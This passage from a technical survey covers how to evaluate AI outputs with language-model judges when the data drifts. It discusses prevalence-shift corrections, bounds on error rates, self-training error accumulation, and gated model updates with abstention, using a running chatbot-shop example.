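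Fiedler recommends checking two things before trusting a corrected comparison: that J is reasonably high, and that the difference in J between the two models, called ΔJ, is close to zero. The second check can miss large errors, because ΔJ adds the changes in sensitivity and specificity, whereas the bias depends on a weighted difference between them. When the supplier made the shop's judge stricter, sensitivity fell by 15 points and specificity rose by 15, so ΔJ was zero. But applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would give a pass rate of 50% when the true rate was 75%. An evaluator should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

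Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose true pass rates differed by five points. The first set fixed ΔJ at 0.05 and varied J. The shared Rogan-Gladen intervals missed the true difference too often even at moderate J, and bias grew as J fell. The second set fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised ΔJ from zero to 0.3. At the largest gap, the shared correction had more bias and worse coverage than the raw judge labels. Using separate seed labels for each model removed much of the bias from Rogan-Gladen but left it imprecise. PPI++ with separate labels had close to 95% coverage as J varied and was comparatively stable as ΔJ grew.

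### A comparison with the wrong sign

The real-data test used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions whose answer key supplies the true labels. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions formed the seed set.

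The shared correction used labels on Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma 3 a challenger with no labelling budget. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The differences below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True difference | Raw judge | Shared Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
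|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges' raw labels made it look worse, and the shared correction roughly doubled or tripled the apparent deficit. The 95% intervals, from −49 to −19 points and from −34 to −12, were both entirely below zero, so they did not reveal that the sign was wrong. Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Together with a small difference in specificity, this lowered Gemma 3's reported rate by about 17 points. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased that drop to about 46 points, which is most of the gap between the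 final estimate of 24% and Gemma 3's true accuracy of 77%.

Separate labels did not fully solve the problem in biology. Even with them, Rogan-Gladen's interval with Mistral Large ran from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size, and with Mistral Large its interval lay entirely above the true value. All these results come from one random split of the questions, so they can't show how often each method would fail.

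Checking J would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths. In maths, the 95% interval for ΔJ included zero with both judges, yet the shared correction indicated with high confidence that Gemma 3 was worse, when it was 0.3 points better. Mistral Large's sensitivity was 89% on Gemma 3 and 95% on Qwen, and the interval for that difference excluded zero, so checking sensitivity and specificity separately would have caught the problem with this judge. Separate checks would also have caught it in engineering, where Mistral Large's specificity was 64% on Gemma 3 and 80% on Qwen. The interval for ΔJ again included zero, but the shared correction gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2.

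Raw labels can also give nearly the right difference by luck. In law, Mistral Large overestimated each model's accuracy by about 39 points. These errors cancelled, so the reported difference was 2.5 points, close to the true difference of 2.6.

All of these checks need human labels on the new model's answers, so they bring back some of the labeling that shared labels were meant to avoid. An evaluator who has a random sample of these labels can use them directly in PPI++.

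### Bounding the error rates instead of fixing them

An evaluator who doubts that the judge's error rates are unchanged may still be willing to assume limits on how far they have moved. Suppose the shop assumes that sensitivity is between 87% and 92% and specificity between 50% and 77%. If the judge passes 74% of outputs, the Rogan-Gladen formula then gives a true pass rate between 57% and 80%. This range includes the true 60%, but it is too wide to establish that quality fell much at all.

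*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds such bounds into a method called constrained maximum likelihood. The method searches for the pass rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed seed table and judge labels most probable, while keeping sensitivity and specificity within the bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the seed labels, so each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, given those labels and no strong prior belief. For the shop's month-one seed set, the intervals are about 87% to 92% for sensitivity and 61% to 77% for specificity.

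The method is meant to reduce noise when human labels are scarce. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, it lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that sorted outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence, with separate bounds for each, lowered the error by up to about 30%.

The paper's theory covers a simpler case, in which the evaluator fixes the error rates at single values. Correct values reduce the variance, but wrong ones leave a bias that more data does not remove. Fixing the rates therefore helps only when the squared bias is smaller than the variance it removes. With the shop's month-one numbers, the formulas imply that an assumed sensitivity must be within about 1.8 points of the truth to help. An assumed specificity can be off by about 7 points, because only a fifth of the answers are bad.

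Constrained maximum likelihood assumes that the seed answers and the judged answers come from the same model, so it does not correct for shift. If the shop used it in month two when only quality had fallen, it would estimate about 68%, slightly better than the 73% it would give without the bounds. If specificity also fell to 50%, the estimate would be 78% with or without the bounds, because the month-one labels contain no evidence that specificity could be so low. Under shift, useful bounds must come from other knowledge about how far the judge's error rates could have moved.

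### Testing a proposed correction

An evaluator may expect a particular prevalence shift before any new labels arrive. For example, the shop's engineers might work out from the search fault that the share of good answers has fallen from 80% to 60%. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, offers a test of whether new human labels support a correction for the expected shift, which the evaluator must choose before seeing those labels.

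For each newly labelled answer, the evaluator divides the probability that the corrected predictions gave to the label by the probability that the old predictions gave it. In month one, 8% of passed answers were bad, and the proposed correction would put that figure at 18%. A passed answer that people find bad therefore gives a ratio of about 2.4, and one that they find good gives 0.89.

The evaluator multiplies the ratios as labels arrive. If the old predictions are right, each ratio averages 1, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every label and stop as soon as the product passes 20, without raising the risk of a false alarm. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. If quality has fallen to 60% and the judge's error rates are unchanged, Choi's formula implies that the shop would need about 45 labels.

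Choi tested the method only in simulations with Gaussian processes, a type of regression model that attaches a variance to each prediction. With no shift, the test gave a false confirmation in 3.25% of runs of up to 200 observations. With a real shift, it confirmed the correction within 50 observations in 96.3% of runs, compared with 99.3% for a conventional test whose sample size was fixed in advance. But the guarantee depends on the old predictions being accurate. When the regression model understated its variance by a factor of two, the false confirmation rate rose to 36.45%.

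Choi stresses that a confirmed correction can also be the wrong size. Suppose specificity has fallen to 50%, the true rate is 60%, and the shop tests Rogan-Gladen's estimate of 73% against the old rate of 80%. New human labels would fit the 73% estimate better than the old rate, so the test would typically confirm the correction after about 51 labels, even though the estimate is 13 points too high. If those 51 answers were a random sample of the month's stream, their human labels alone would give the right rate on average, with a margin of about 13 points.

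## Theory of self-training: when errors accumulate and when they stay bounded

Correcting a pass rate leaves the judge's individual labels as they were. An evaluator who needs better individual labels can retrain the judge, but without new human labels, the only labels for new outputs are the judge's own. Self-training means updating a model on these pseudo-labels. In its basic form it has four steps:

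1. Fit a model to the seed set.
2. Use the model to label the next batch of outputs.
3. Fit a new model to those pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later batch, always labelling with the newest model.

Gomes and colleagues describe a common variant that keeps only the pseudo-labels with high confidence scores and adds them to the existing training data. The evaluator then has to decide how to measure confidence and how much to require.

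### What unlabelled outputs cannot show

Some changes leave no trace in the outputs. Gomes and colleagues adapt a table from earlier work by Žliobaitė that sorts changes by whether the outputs, the right labels or both are different:

| | Right label for a given output changes | Right label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of outputs changes | Important and observable | Observable |
| Mix of outputs stays the same | Important but unobservable | No drift |

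The shortened refund period belongs in the bottom left cell because it makes 1,000 answers a month wrong without changing how they look. A self-trained judge would pass most of these answers, and the next judge would be trained on those passes. More unlabelled answers would not help, because nothing in them reflects the new rule. For the same reason, no drift detector that uses only the outputs could detect the change.

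A detector can show that the outputs have changed, but not whether their correct labels have changed too. Even a real loss of accuracy may be hard to detect without labels. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. Any guarantee for self-training therefore needs an assumption that connects the outputs to their labels.

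### Why small steps can succeed where one jump fails

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, gave the first useful error bound for self-training on gradually changing data. One of their examples shows why intermediate batches matter. In an invented chatbot version, each answer has two scores, one for agreement with the shop's policy and one for length:

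| | Good answers | Bad answers | Judge that uses only length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | All right |
| Batch 1 | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) | All right |
| Batch 2 | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) | All wrong |

If the evaluator skips batch 1, every pseudo-label in batch 2 is wrong and the new model learns them. If it trains on batch 1 first, the pseudo-labels there are still right, but good and bad answers are much closer in length than before. Kumar and colleagues limit the size of the model's weights and penalise outputs that lie too close to its decision boundary. Under these constraints, the new model needs a weight of at least 0.8 on policy and at most 0.6 on length to separate batch 1 by the required margin. That model labels all of batch 2 correctly.

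The limit on the weights is essential. Without it, the old model already fits its own pseudo-labels perfectly, so refitting need not change it. The same is true if the pseudo-labels are probabilities instead of definite passes and fails. The new model learns from where the outputs lie and where the gaps between them are.

The theory covers linear classifiers and makes three main assumptions. For every batch, some classifier must separate good outputs from bad ones well, though it can be a different classifier each time. Between consecutive batches, every output in each class must move by less than the margin, and the share of good outputs must stay the same.

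The limit on movement applies to the output that moves furthest, so it excludes some changes that look gradual. If a shop sends 10% of its customers to a new chatbot, then 20%, and so on, each answer from the new chatbot may still be far from anything the old one wrote. Assuming a fixed share of good outputs restricts an evaluator even more, because it rules out the change in pass rate that the evaluator usually wants to measure. *ADAPT* (2025), which applies self-training to malware detection, relies on the same theorem and assumption.

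### How errors multiply

Kumar and colleagues measure error with a loss that is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a correct one outside the margin, and in between for a correct one inside it. The average loss is therefore never lower than the error rate. If ρ is the largest movement between two batches and the margin is 1/R, one update gives

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + sampling error

where α* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach on the new batch. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of unlabelled outputs.

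The multiplier has two sources. First, outputs near the boundary may cross it as they move, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels can be up to 1/(1 − ρR) times the old loss. Second, refitting can produce a true error rate twice that share, because classifiers that fit the pseudo-labels equally well can differ in accuracy. For example, if 3% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would disagree with that 3%. Another classifier could fit equally well by accepting all the wrong pseudo-labels and mislabelling a different 3% of outputs, which would make its true error rate 6%.

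The new model labels the next batch, so its errors carry into the next update. Suppose a judge starts with an error rate of 2% and each update multiplies it by 1.5. The rate rises to 3% after one update and 15.2% after five. The theorem allows faster growth, since its multiplier is never below 2. With a multiplier of exactly 2, its upper bound after five updates would be 64%, even if α* and the sampling error were zero.

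Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the error actually grows exponentially, which an upper bound alone would not show. Outputs lie on a line, and the judge passes everything above zero. Half of the outputs are bad and stay at −10. The other half are good. Almost all of the good outputs start at about 1, but a few (2% of all outputs in this version) lie at −0.1, where the judge wrongly fails them. Good outputs then move to −0.1 in waves, stopping halfway for one batch so that no single step is too large.

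| Updates | Good outputs that have just crossed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% |
| 6 | 4% | 9% |
| 8 | 8% | 17% |
| 10 | 16% | 33% |
| 12 | 17% | 50% |

A cut-off at −5 would label every output correctly throughout. Self-training never reaches it, because the judge labels outputs that cross zero as fails, and refitting keeps the cut-off between those outputs and the ones still labelled as passes. The judge does not change through the first nine updates, so the error rate during those updates would have been the same without retraining.

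Retraining can also do harm when there is no drift. Kumar and colleagues prove that without drift, the loss after T updates is at most T + 1 times the initial loss, so a 2% loss could rise to as much as 12% after five updates. They also show that a single update can double the loss, even though the loss would have stayed the same if the classifier had not been updated.

Errors need not accumulate if the data have enough structure. Kumar and colleagues prove that an idealised version of self-training, started from a nearly optimal classifier, recovers the best classifier at every step if each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, the clouds move slowly and stay well apart, and unlabelled data are unlimited. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) generalises this idea with a modified algorithm that prepares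 each new model for the worst nearby change of a permitted kind. As the number of updates increases, the error bound grows exponentially, grows linearly or stays constant, depending on how tightly the permitted kinds of change constrain the data. An evaluator would need to know that real outputs obey such a constraint, which unlabelled outputs alone cannot establish.

### A bound that adds errors instead of multiplying them

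Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound in which each update adds to the error instead of multiplying it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss after T updates is at most about

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

The terms have the following meanings:

- ε₀ is the first model's loss on the kind of outputs in the seed set.
- Δ is the average distance between consecutive batches, so TΔ is the total distance that the stream has travelled.
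- n is the number of unlabelled outputs in each batch, and T/√n is the accumulated error from fitting each model to a finite batch. For simplicity, Wang and colleagues assume that the seed set also has n labels, far more than the shop's 200.
- 1/√(nT) depends on the total number of outputs used so far, and it shrinks as that number grows.

If each update added one percentage point to a 2% error rate, the rate would be 7% after five updates and 12% after ten. If each update instead multiplied the rate by 1.5, it would be 15% after five updates and pass 100% at the tenth.

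Wang and colleagues get this result by changing several assumptions. They require the model's score to change smoothly as an output changes, and the loss to change smoothly with the score. A fixed model's loss can then rise between two batches by at most a constant times the distance between the batches. They also fit the new model to the old model's scores, which it can reproduce closely, so refitting adds only a sampling error. Their analysis also covers neural networks and many more loss functions.

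The most important change in Wang and colleagues' analysis is how it measures the distance between successive batches. Kumar and colleagues use the largest movement of any output, so a batch in which 1% of outputs move is as far from the previous one as a batch in which 16% make the same move. Wang and colleagues can use the average movement instead, which makes the second change 16 times as large. In the example with the waves, Δ therefore keeps growing, and the new bound grows with it. The two results are compatible because the new bound grows linearly with the number of updates only if the steps stay about the same size.

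Their distance also includes the true labels, so the analysis allows the pass rate or the human standard to change, and such a change increases Δ. But the evaluator then cannot calculate the bound, because Δ cannot be measured from unlabelled data. He, Wang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, an extended version of the same analysis. To estimate Δ, they assume that for some features the right label never changes, which rules out cases like the new refund period.

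The bound also affects how often to retrain. If the stream's total movement over a year is fixed, retraining more often divides it into smaller steps, which leaves TΔ the same but increases T/√n. If the shop replaced each monthly batch of 10,000 answers with four batches of 2,500, T would quadruple and √n would halve, so T/√n would be eight times as large. But Kumar and colleagues' theory requires every step to be smaller than the margin. Together, the results favour the fewest updates that keep each step small enough. Wang and colleagues likewise find that the best number of updates is never below the total distance divided by the largest average step allowed.

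An evaluator often has no such choice. If the shop replaces its chatbot overnight, there are no intermediate answers to learn from, however often the evaluator retrains the judge. He et al. propose generating artificial intermediate batches by interpolating between the old and new data. This shortens the steps, but the pseudo-labels still have to be correct at each one.

### A prompted judge whose weights never change

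Many judges are language models that evaluators prompt but never retrain. Their labels on one batch do not affect how they label the next, so errors cannot compound through refitting, and neither self-training bound applies directly. These judges can still become less accurate as the outputs change. In the example with the waves, retraining left the classifier unchanged for nine updates, so a frozen judge with the same cut-off would make the same errors over that period.

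Wang and colleagues' closest result to this case concerns a fixed model, whose loss rises by at most a constant times the distance the outputs and labels have moved. The loss of a judge that nobody retrains is therefore at most ε₀ plus a multiple of TΔ, without the sampling terms. Their bound for self-training is no lower, so it does not show that retraining is better than leaving the model alone. Evidence for retraining has to come from experiments and examples like the two-score one.

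Even this limit is hard to apply to a language model. It requires a measure of distance between texts under which similar answers always get similar scores, but adding "not" can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The result also applies to a smooth score, whereas a small change in the score can flip a pass or fail verdict near the threshold.

A frozen judge can still create feedback if an evaluator adds the judge's earlier verdicts to its prompt as worked examples, or fine-tunes a cheaper judge on them. Fine-tuning on a series of batches is self-training, though current language models are far more complex than the linear classifiers in Kumar and colleagues' proofs. Adding examples to a prompt doesn't refit the model, so neither theory covers it.

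### What fresh human labels do to the recursion

A steady supply of human labels can stop feedback from amplifying a model's bias without limit. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a model that developers retrain on all the data collected so far. Each round adds m outputs with human labels and k outputs with the model's own labels. The paper's theorem on this feedback applies to many measures of bias, including the gap between the model's pass rate and the human one.

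The theorem assumes that a model's average pass rate is within a small error δ of the average pass rate in its training labels, whatever those labels are. The gap between the model's average pass rate and people's then never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. With 200 human labels (m) and 9,800 judge labels (k) a month, the limit is 50δ.

Mixing in human labels keeps the error bounded because it brings each round's data closer to the truth. If the pass rate in the training data is g points too high, the new model's pass rate can be up to g + δ points too high. The model supplies 98% of the next round's labels and humans supply the rest, so the pass rate in those labels is at most 0.98(g + δ) points too high. Over repeated rounds, this limit levels off at 49δ for the training data and 50δ for the model.

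The limit is useful only if δ is very small. A δ of 0.1 points allows a gap of 5 points, but a δ of 1 point allows a gap of 50. Labelling 1,000 of the 10,000 answers by hand would reduce the multiplier from 50 to 10, while with no human labels there would be no limit.

Keeping δ small can conflict with following drift. Suppose two thirds of a group of answers are good, but a judge cannot tell which. If it gives each answer the likelier label, it passes them all, and the next model learns that the whole group is good. Taori and Hashimoto show that drawing labels at random in the right proportions would preserve the pass rate, though 44% of individual labels would be wrong instead of 33%. Kumar and colleagues' method needs definite labels to make the model change, but always choosing the likelier label can overstate how common the majority label is.

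Taori and Hashimoto also assume that the mix of outputs and the human standard stay fixed, so their theorem bounds the error from feedback but not from drift. When either drifts, an evaluator can restart the process by fitting a new model only to human labels from the current batch. This resets T to zero, and ε₀ becomes the new model's loss, which may be high if the model is trained on only 200 labels.

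Adding the new human labels to the pseudo-labels without giving them extra weight may achieve little. After the refund period changes, about 20 of the month's 200 human labels would be for answers that give the period as 30 days, and all 20 would be fails. The judge would label about 980 more such answers and pass about 880 of them. An evaluator who compared the 20 human labels with the judge's verdicts would see the mistake at once, but a model trained on all the labels would still learn to pass these answers.

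## Experiments with self-training on changing data

Kumar and colleagues proved error bounds and also tested self-training on three sets of changing data. They trained each model on true labels only at the start and on its own pseudo-labels afterwards.

- **Gaussian** consists of computer-generated points in 100 dimensions, in two classes whose centres and spreads move over time. The model had 500 labelled points, followed by ten unlabelled batches of 500.
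- **Rotating MNIST** consists of images of handwritten digits, which the researchers turned by up to 60 degrees. The model had true labels only for images turned by 5 degrees or less.
- **Portraits** consists of American high-school yearbook photographs, which the model sorts by gender. It had 2,000 labelled photographs from 1905 to 1935 and 14,000 unlabelled ones from the years up to 1969. The test used photographs from 1969 to 1973.

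Only Portraits has natural drift. The table gives accuracy on the last batch, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gaussian | Rotating MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 47.7% | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the last batch only | 49.6% | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5% | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training, batch by batch | 98.8% | 87.9% | 83.8% |

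Self-training on the batches in order helped in every experiment, but it helped least on Portraits, the natural data. The first Portraits model was about 98% accurate on photographs from its own period, and gradual self-training recovered little more than a third of the accuracy lost from that level.

The experiments also supported the theory's claim that the model needs regularisation and definite labels. In a second set of runs on the rotated digits, gradual self-training reached 84% accuracy. This fell to 46% without regularisation and to 44% with probabilities as labels. More unlabelled data did not make up for missing regularisation. With 20,000 images, the unregularised model reached 55%, compared with 87% for the regularised one.

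In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced upright digits with fully rotated ones, a twentieth at a time, instead of turning every digit slightly. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as self-training on the last batch alone. The shop's staged move to a new chatbot would be this kind of change.

The datasets already included true labels for the last batch, so nobody had to collect fresh ones for the test. The human standard also stayed fixed, since a rotated 4 is still a 4. The results therefore don't apply to cases like the shortened refund period.

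### Deciding which pseudo-labels to trust

Later stream methods mostly try to keep wrong pseudo-labels out of the training data, most simply with a confidence threshold. According to Gomes and colleagues, one research group compared several versions and got the best results by processing outputs in batches, scoring confidence by distance and using a fixed threshold.

A threshold works only if confident labels are usually right, and drift can make them wrong. Tan, Lee and Salehi (2019), in *Online Semi-Supervised Concept Drift Detection with Density Estimation*, warn that confidence scores become unreliable when the classes change but the inputs look the same, as with the shop's refund rule.

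Cluster-based methods group similar outputs and give each new output the most common true label in its nearest group. To save memory, they store summaries of many small groups instead of every output. They have no basis for labelling a new output if its nearest group contains no labelled outputs. If the shop's new chatbot wrote answers unlike any in the seed set, these methods could leave them unlabelled, whereas an ordinary classifier would always choose a label.

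Ensembles combine several classifiers. In co-training, two classifiers learn from different features of the same outputs, and each passes its most confident labels to the other. This requires that, within each class, one set of features gives no information about the other. Gomes and colleagues note that when the data changes, both classifiers may be confidently wrong and make each other worse. The members of larger ensembles can also converge on the same decisions as they train one another.

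Some ensembles keep old classifiers in case earlier conditions return. Tan and colleagues point out that such methods suit recurring changes but not new ones. Their system trains one classifier on the whole stream so far and a second on the current batch's labels. When the two differ enough, the system stops updating the first, and if the difference keeps growing, it replaces the first with the second. The comparison requires some current labels. In one example on a synthetic stream, 60% of the data was labeled.

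Late labels weaken these safeguards. Gomes and colleagues tested an ensemble that resets its members after detecting drift, using a synthetic stream of 100,000 examples with three sudden changes. When true labels arrived 10,000 examples late, the resets were also about 10,000 examples late. Accuracy stayed low for longer and fell below 50% on a task with two equally common classes.

### Replaying old labels with a short memory

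Another way to limit errors is replay, in which each update also trains on stored older data. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Drifted Stream Learning with Short Lookback*, combine replay with clustering. Their method keeps the initial true labels throughout but can store only 100 later examples. For each new batch, it works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on the initial true labels and the previous batch's pseudo-labels, then use it to label the new batch. The network also turns each example into a list of numbers, its embedding.
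2. Average the embeddings in each class to find the class's centre. Move each example to the class with the nearest centre, recalculate the centres and repeat until they settle.
3. Adjust the centres to preserve the relationships between classes in the initial labelled data, then assign the labels again.
4. Retrain the network on the initial labels and the new pseudo-labels.

The second step lets the shape of the new data override the old classifier's predictions. The third step assumes that the classes keep their meaning, so it would make a judge keep applying the old refund rule.

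The retraining step is designed to stop the network from forgetting earlier data. It searches for what Ren and colleagues call a flat region, where the weights still work after small changes. The algorithm first finds the small change to the weights that most increases the loss on the new batch, considering only directions that mattered for earlier data. It then reduces the loss under that change by moving the weights in other directions, so that performance on earlier data changes as little as possible.

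Ren and colleagues used four synthetic streams and four ordinary classification datasets that they regrouped to imitate drift, so all the drift was artificial. After the last batch, they tested the final model on every batch in the stream, using labels that came with the datasets. The table's column averages over all eight datasets are calculated from their results.

| Method | One synthetic stream | Handwritten digits | Satellite images | Spam | Average of all eight |
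|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 36.7% | 43.9% | 31.8% | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| Confident pseudo-labels | 53.1% | 40.6% | 38.5% | 96.6% | 61.7% |
| Record, an earlier replay method | 88.3% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 96.5% | 72.3% |
| Short lookback | 89.4% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 97.3% | 77.0% |
| True labels for every batch | 90.7% | 92.1% | 81.6% | 97.1% | 86.6% |

On average, the short-lookback method closed about two thirds of the gap between no updates and a full supply of true labels. Results varied a lot between datasets. The method nearly matched full labelling on the synthetic stream but was 26 points behind on handwritten digits.

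The original model was already 96.5% accurate on spam, so updating it could improve accuracy very little. Updating it with EAML, a method that aligns the features of old and new data instead of using pseudo-labels, reduced accuracy to 72.5%. Without current labels, an evaluator would not know whether the judge was already so accurate that an update could barely improve it but could make it much worse.

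These figures measure how well the final model retains what it learned from the whole stream. An evaluator who only needs labels for new outputs cares more about accuracy on each batch as it arrives. Ren and colleagues also plotted this accuracy and found that their method beat the alternatives and sometimes came close to full labelling.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. On one synthetic stream and the satellite images, accuracy fell when they chose pseudo-labels by confidence or by Record's method instead of clustering. On the satellite images, it also fell when they dropped the fixed relationships between classes or the search for a flat region. Each part seems to help, but each test used only one or two datasets, so it is unclear how much each part would help on other data.

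### Training language-model judges without human labels

All the results so far come from small classifiers that sort points, images or simple records. A language-model judge starts with much more general knowledge, so it may need fewer labels, but its mistakes may also be harder to recognise.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), by Tianlu Wang and colleagues at Meta, is an early example of training such a judge without human preference labels. They had a language model respond to an instruction and then to an altered version of it. They treated the second response as the worse answer to the original instruction. The judge compared the two responses, and they trained it on the judgments that preferred the first. They repeated the process with the improved judge. Over several rounds, the accuracy of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known preferences, rose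 from 75.4% to 88.3%.

Unlike ordinary self-training, this method takes the "correct" verdict from how the researchers made each pair, not from the judge. The filter removes judgments that pick the wrong response, so the process is less likely to reinforce the judge's own mistakes. It would still pass on errors from pairs in which the supposedly worse response was actually better. RewardBench is also a fixed benchmark with existing labels, so the gain does not show that the judge would stay accurate as the outputs it evaluates change.

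An evaluator could instead train a judge on another model's verdicts. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence against relying on a second model to catch the first one's errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges and decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options, tend to be wrong about the same items. If so, two judges that trained each other would lack the independent information that co-training requires, and their shared mistakes would remain in the pseudo-labels.

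### Updating a model only after a measured gain

SHIFT-JEV requires true labels for each new kind of data instead of using pseudo-labels. Saeed and colleagues tested it on language models that act as decision models. Such a model could grade chatbot answers, but the experiments used public classification tasks, such as sorting customers' banking questions by subject. These experiments are closer to language-model judging than those with small classifiers, but they did not measure agreement with people about the quality of AI outputs.

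The system decides whether to keep each update in four steps:

1. Train a candidate on the new labelled data and a sample of stored older examples, with penalties for moving too far from the current model's behaviour.
2. Halfway through, compare the candidate with the current model on held-out examples. Stop if the data show no sign of a shift and the candidate wins no more examples than it loses.
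3. Test the half-trained and fully trained candidates on 80 held-out examples of the new data. A candidate passes only if its gain is statistically significant at the 10% level and its accuracy on older data falls by no more than five points.
4. Use the better of the candidates that pass, or keep the current model if neither does.

The significance test counts only the examples on which exactly one of the two models is right. Suppose a candidate corrects six of the current model's mistakes and introduces none. If the update made no real difference, a result at least this good would have a probability of 1.6%, so the candidate passes. A candidate that corrects 11 mistakes and introduces five also has a net gain of six, but the probability is 10.5%, so it fails.

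A candidate that does not really help has at most a 10% chance of passing. Since there are two candidates, the chance of accepting a useless update is at most 20%. These limits hold regardless of how the candidates learned, provided that the held-out examples are a fair sample of the new data and were not used in training.

### What the gate achieved

Saeed and colleagues built a data stream with four stages. The first contained banking questions with 77 possible subjects. The second was a control with more data of the same kind, so an update should not help. The third contained financial tweets, and the fourth contained customer requests, half of which fitted none of the listed subjects. The texts were real, but the changes between stages were artificial. Each stage supplied 560 true labels: 300 for training, 80 for the gate and 180 for other checks.

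In all three runs on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, the gate correctly rejected the control update and accepted the other three. Final accuracy averaged 70.5% across the original data and the three new kinds, compared with 68.1% for the best alternative and 66.7% for plain fine-tuning. The test again used labels that came with the datasets.

Most of this improvement came from the training method. Removing replay lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, while removing the gate lowered it by only 1.2. But final accuracy was 4.6 points lower with an earlier version of the gate, which adapted the model only when its performance had fallen or the inputs looked different. That version did not adapt the model to the customer requests, because the model performed no worse on them than before, and so it missed a possible gain of about ten points.

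The number of labels also affected the decision. The gate rejected the update with 75 labelled banking questions, but with 150 it accepted one that raised accuracy on those questions from 18% to 40%. With 300, accuracy reached 47%.

The gate worked less well on the larger Qwen3-4B. It rejected the update on financial tweets in all three runs, although the candidates had gained 2.5 to 7.5 points on the held-out examples. Final accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 80.3% to 81.2% for methods that always updated, though the differences were not statistically significant. A better model has less room to improve, and 80 examples are too few to confirm small gains.

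The shop would face the same problem. Suppose retraining corrects the judge's label on 7% of answers and makes a correct label wrong on 3%, which would cut the judge's error rate from 14% to 10%. With 80 held-out labels, that update would pass the significance test only about three times in ten. The shop would need about 300 held-out labels for the update to pass four times in five.

### Declining to judge

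SHIFT-JEV can also abstain and leave uncertain cases to a person. It estimates the risk of error from signals such as how close the two most likely options are, and answers only when that risk is below a threshold.

Saeed and colleagues split their labelled data in half to choose the threshold. They use the first half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, and the second half to test those thresholds, starting with the strictest. A threshold passes if the upper 90% confidence limit on the error rate among answered cases is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed. If new cases come from the same source as the labelled data, the true error rate among answered cases is below the target with at least 90% probability. The method gives no such guarantee for a new kind of data.

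This test is harder to pass with a small seed set. Suppose the shop kept 100 seed answers for the second half, set a target error rate of 10% and tried a threshold at which the judge gave a verdict on 60 of them. To pass, the judge could make at most two mistakes, an observed error rate of about 3%.

Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the original data only, then tested the thresholds on nine kinds of shifted data in three runs, or 27 tests per model. The target error rate was 10%.

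| Model and method | Share of cases answered | Average error rate | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, highest option probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, simpler learned risk score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SHIFT-JEV | 33% | 5.2% | 4 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest option probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, simpler learned risk score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
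| Qwen3-4B, SHIFT-JEV | 60% | 6.2% | 6 of 27 |

Learning to predict errors worked better than relying on the model's highest probability, especially for the smaller model. SHIFT-JEV's extra components added little to the simpler risk score. SHIFT-JEV met the 5% target by answering almost nothing, so it wasn't useful at that target.

Abstention cannot remove errors that the model makes confidently. On banking questions and financial tweets, Qwen3-0.6B was wrong 30% to 60% of the time even on the 5% of cases where it was most confident. A model that trained itself on only those cases would still have learned from many wrong labels. When the researchers removed the correct answer from the list of options, SHIFT-JEV abstained on only about 40% of cases with either model.

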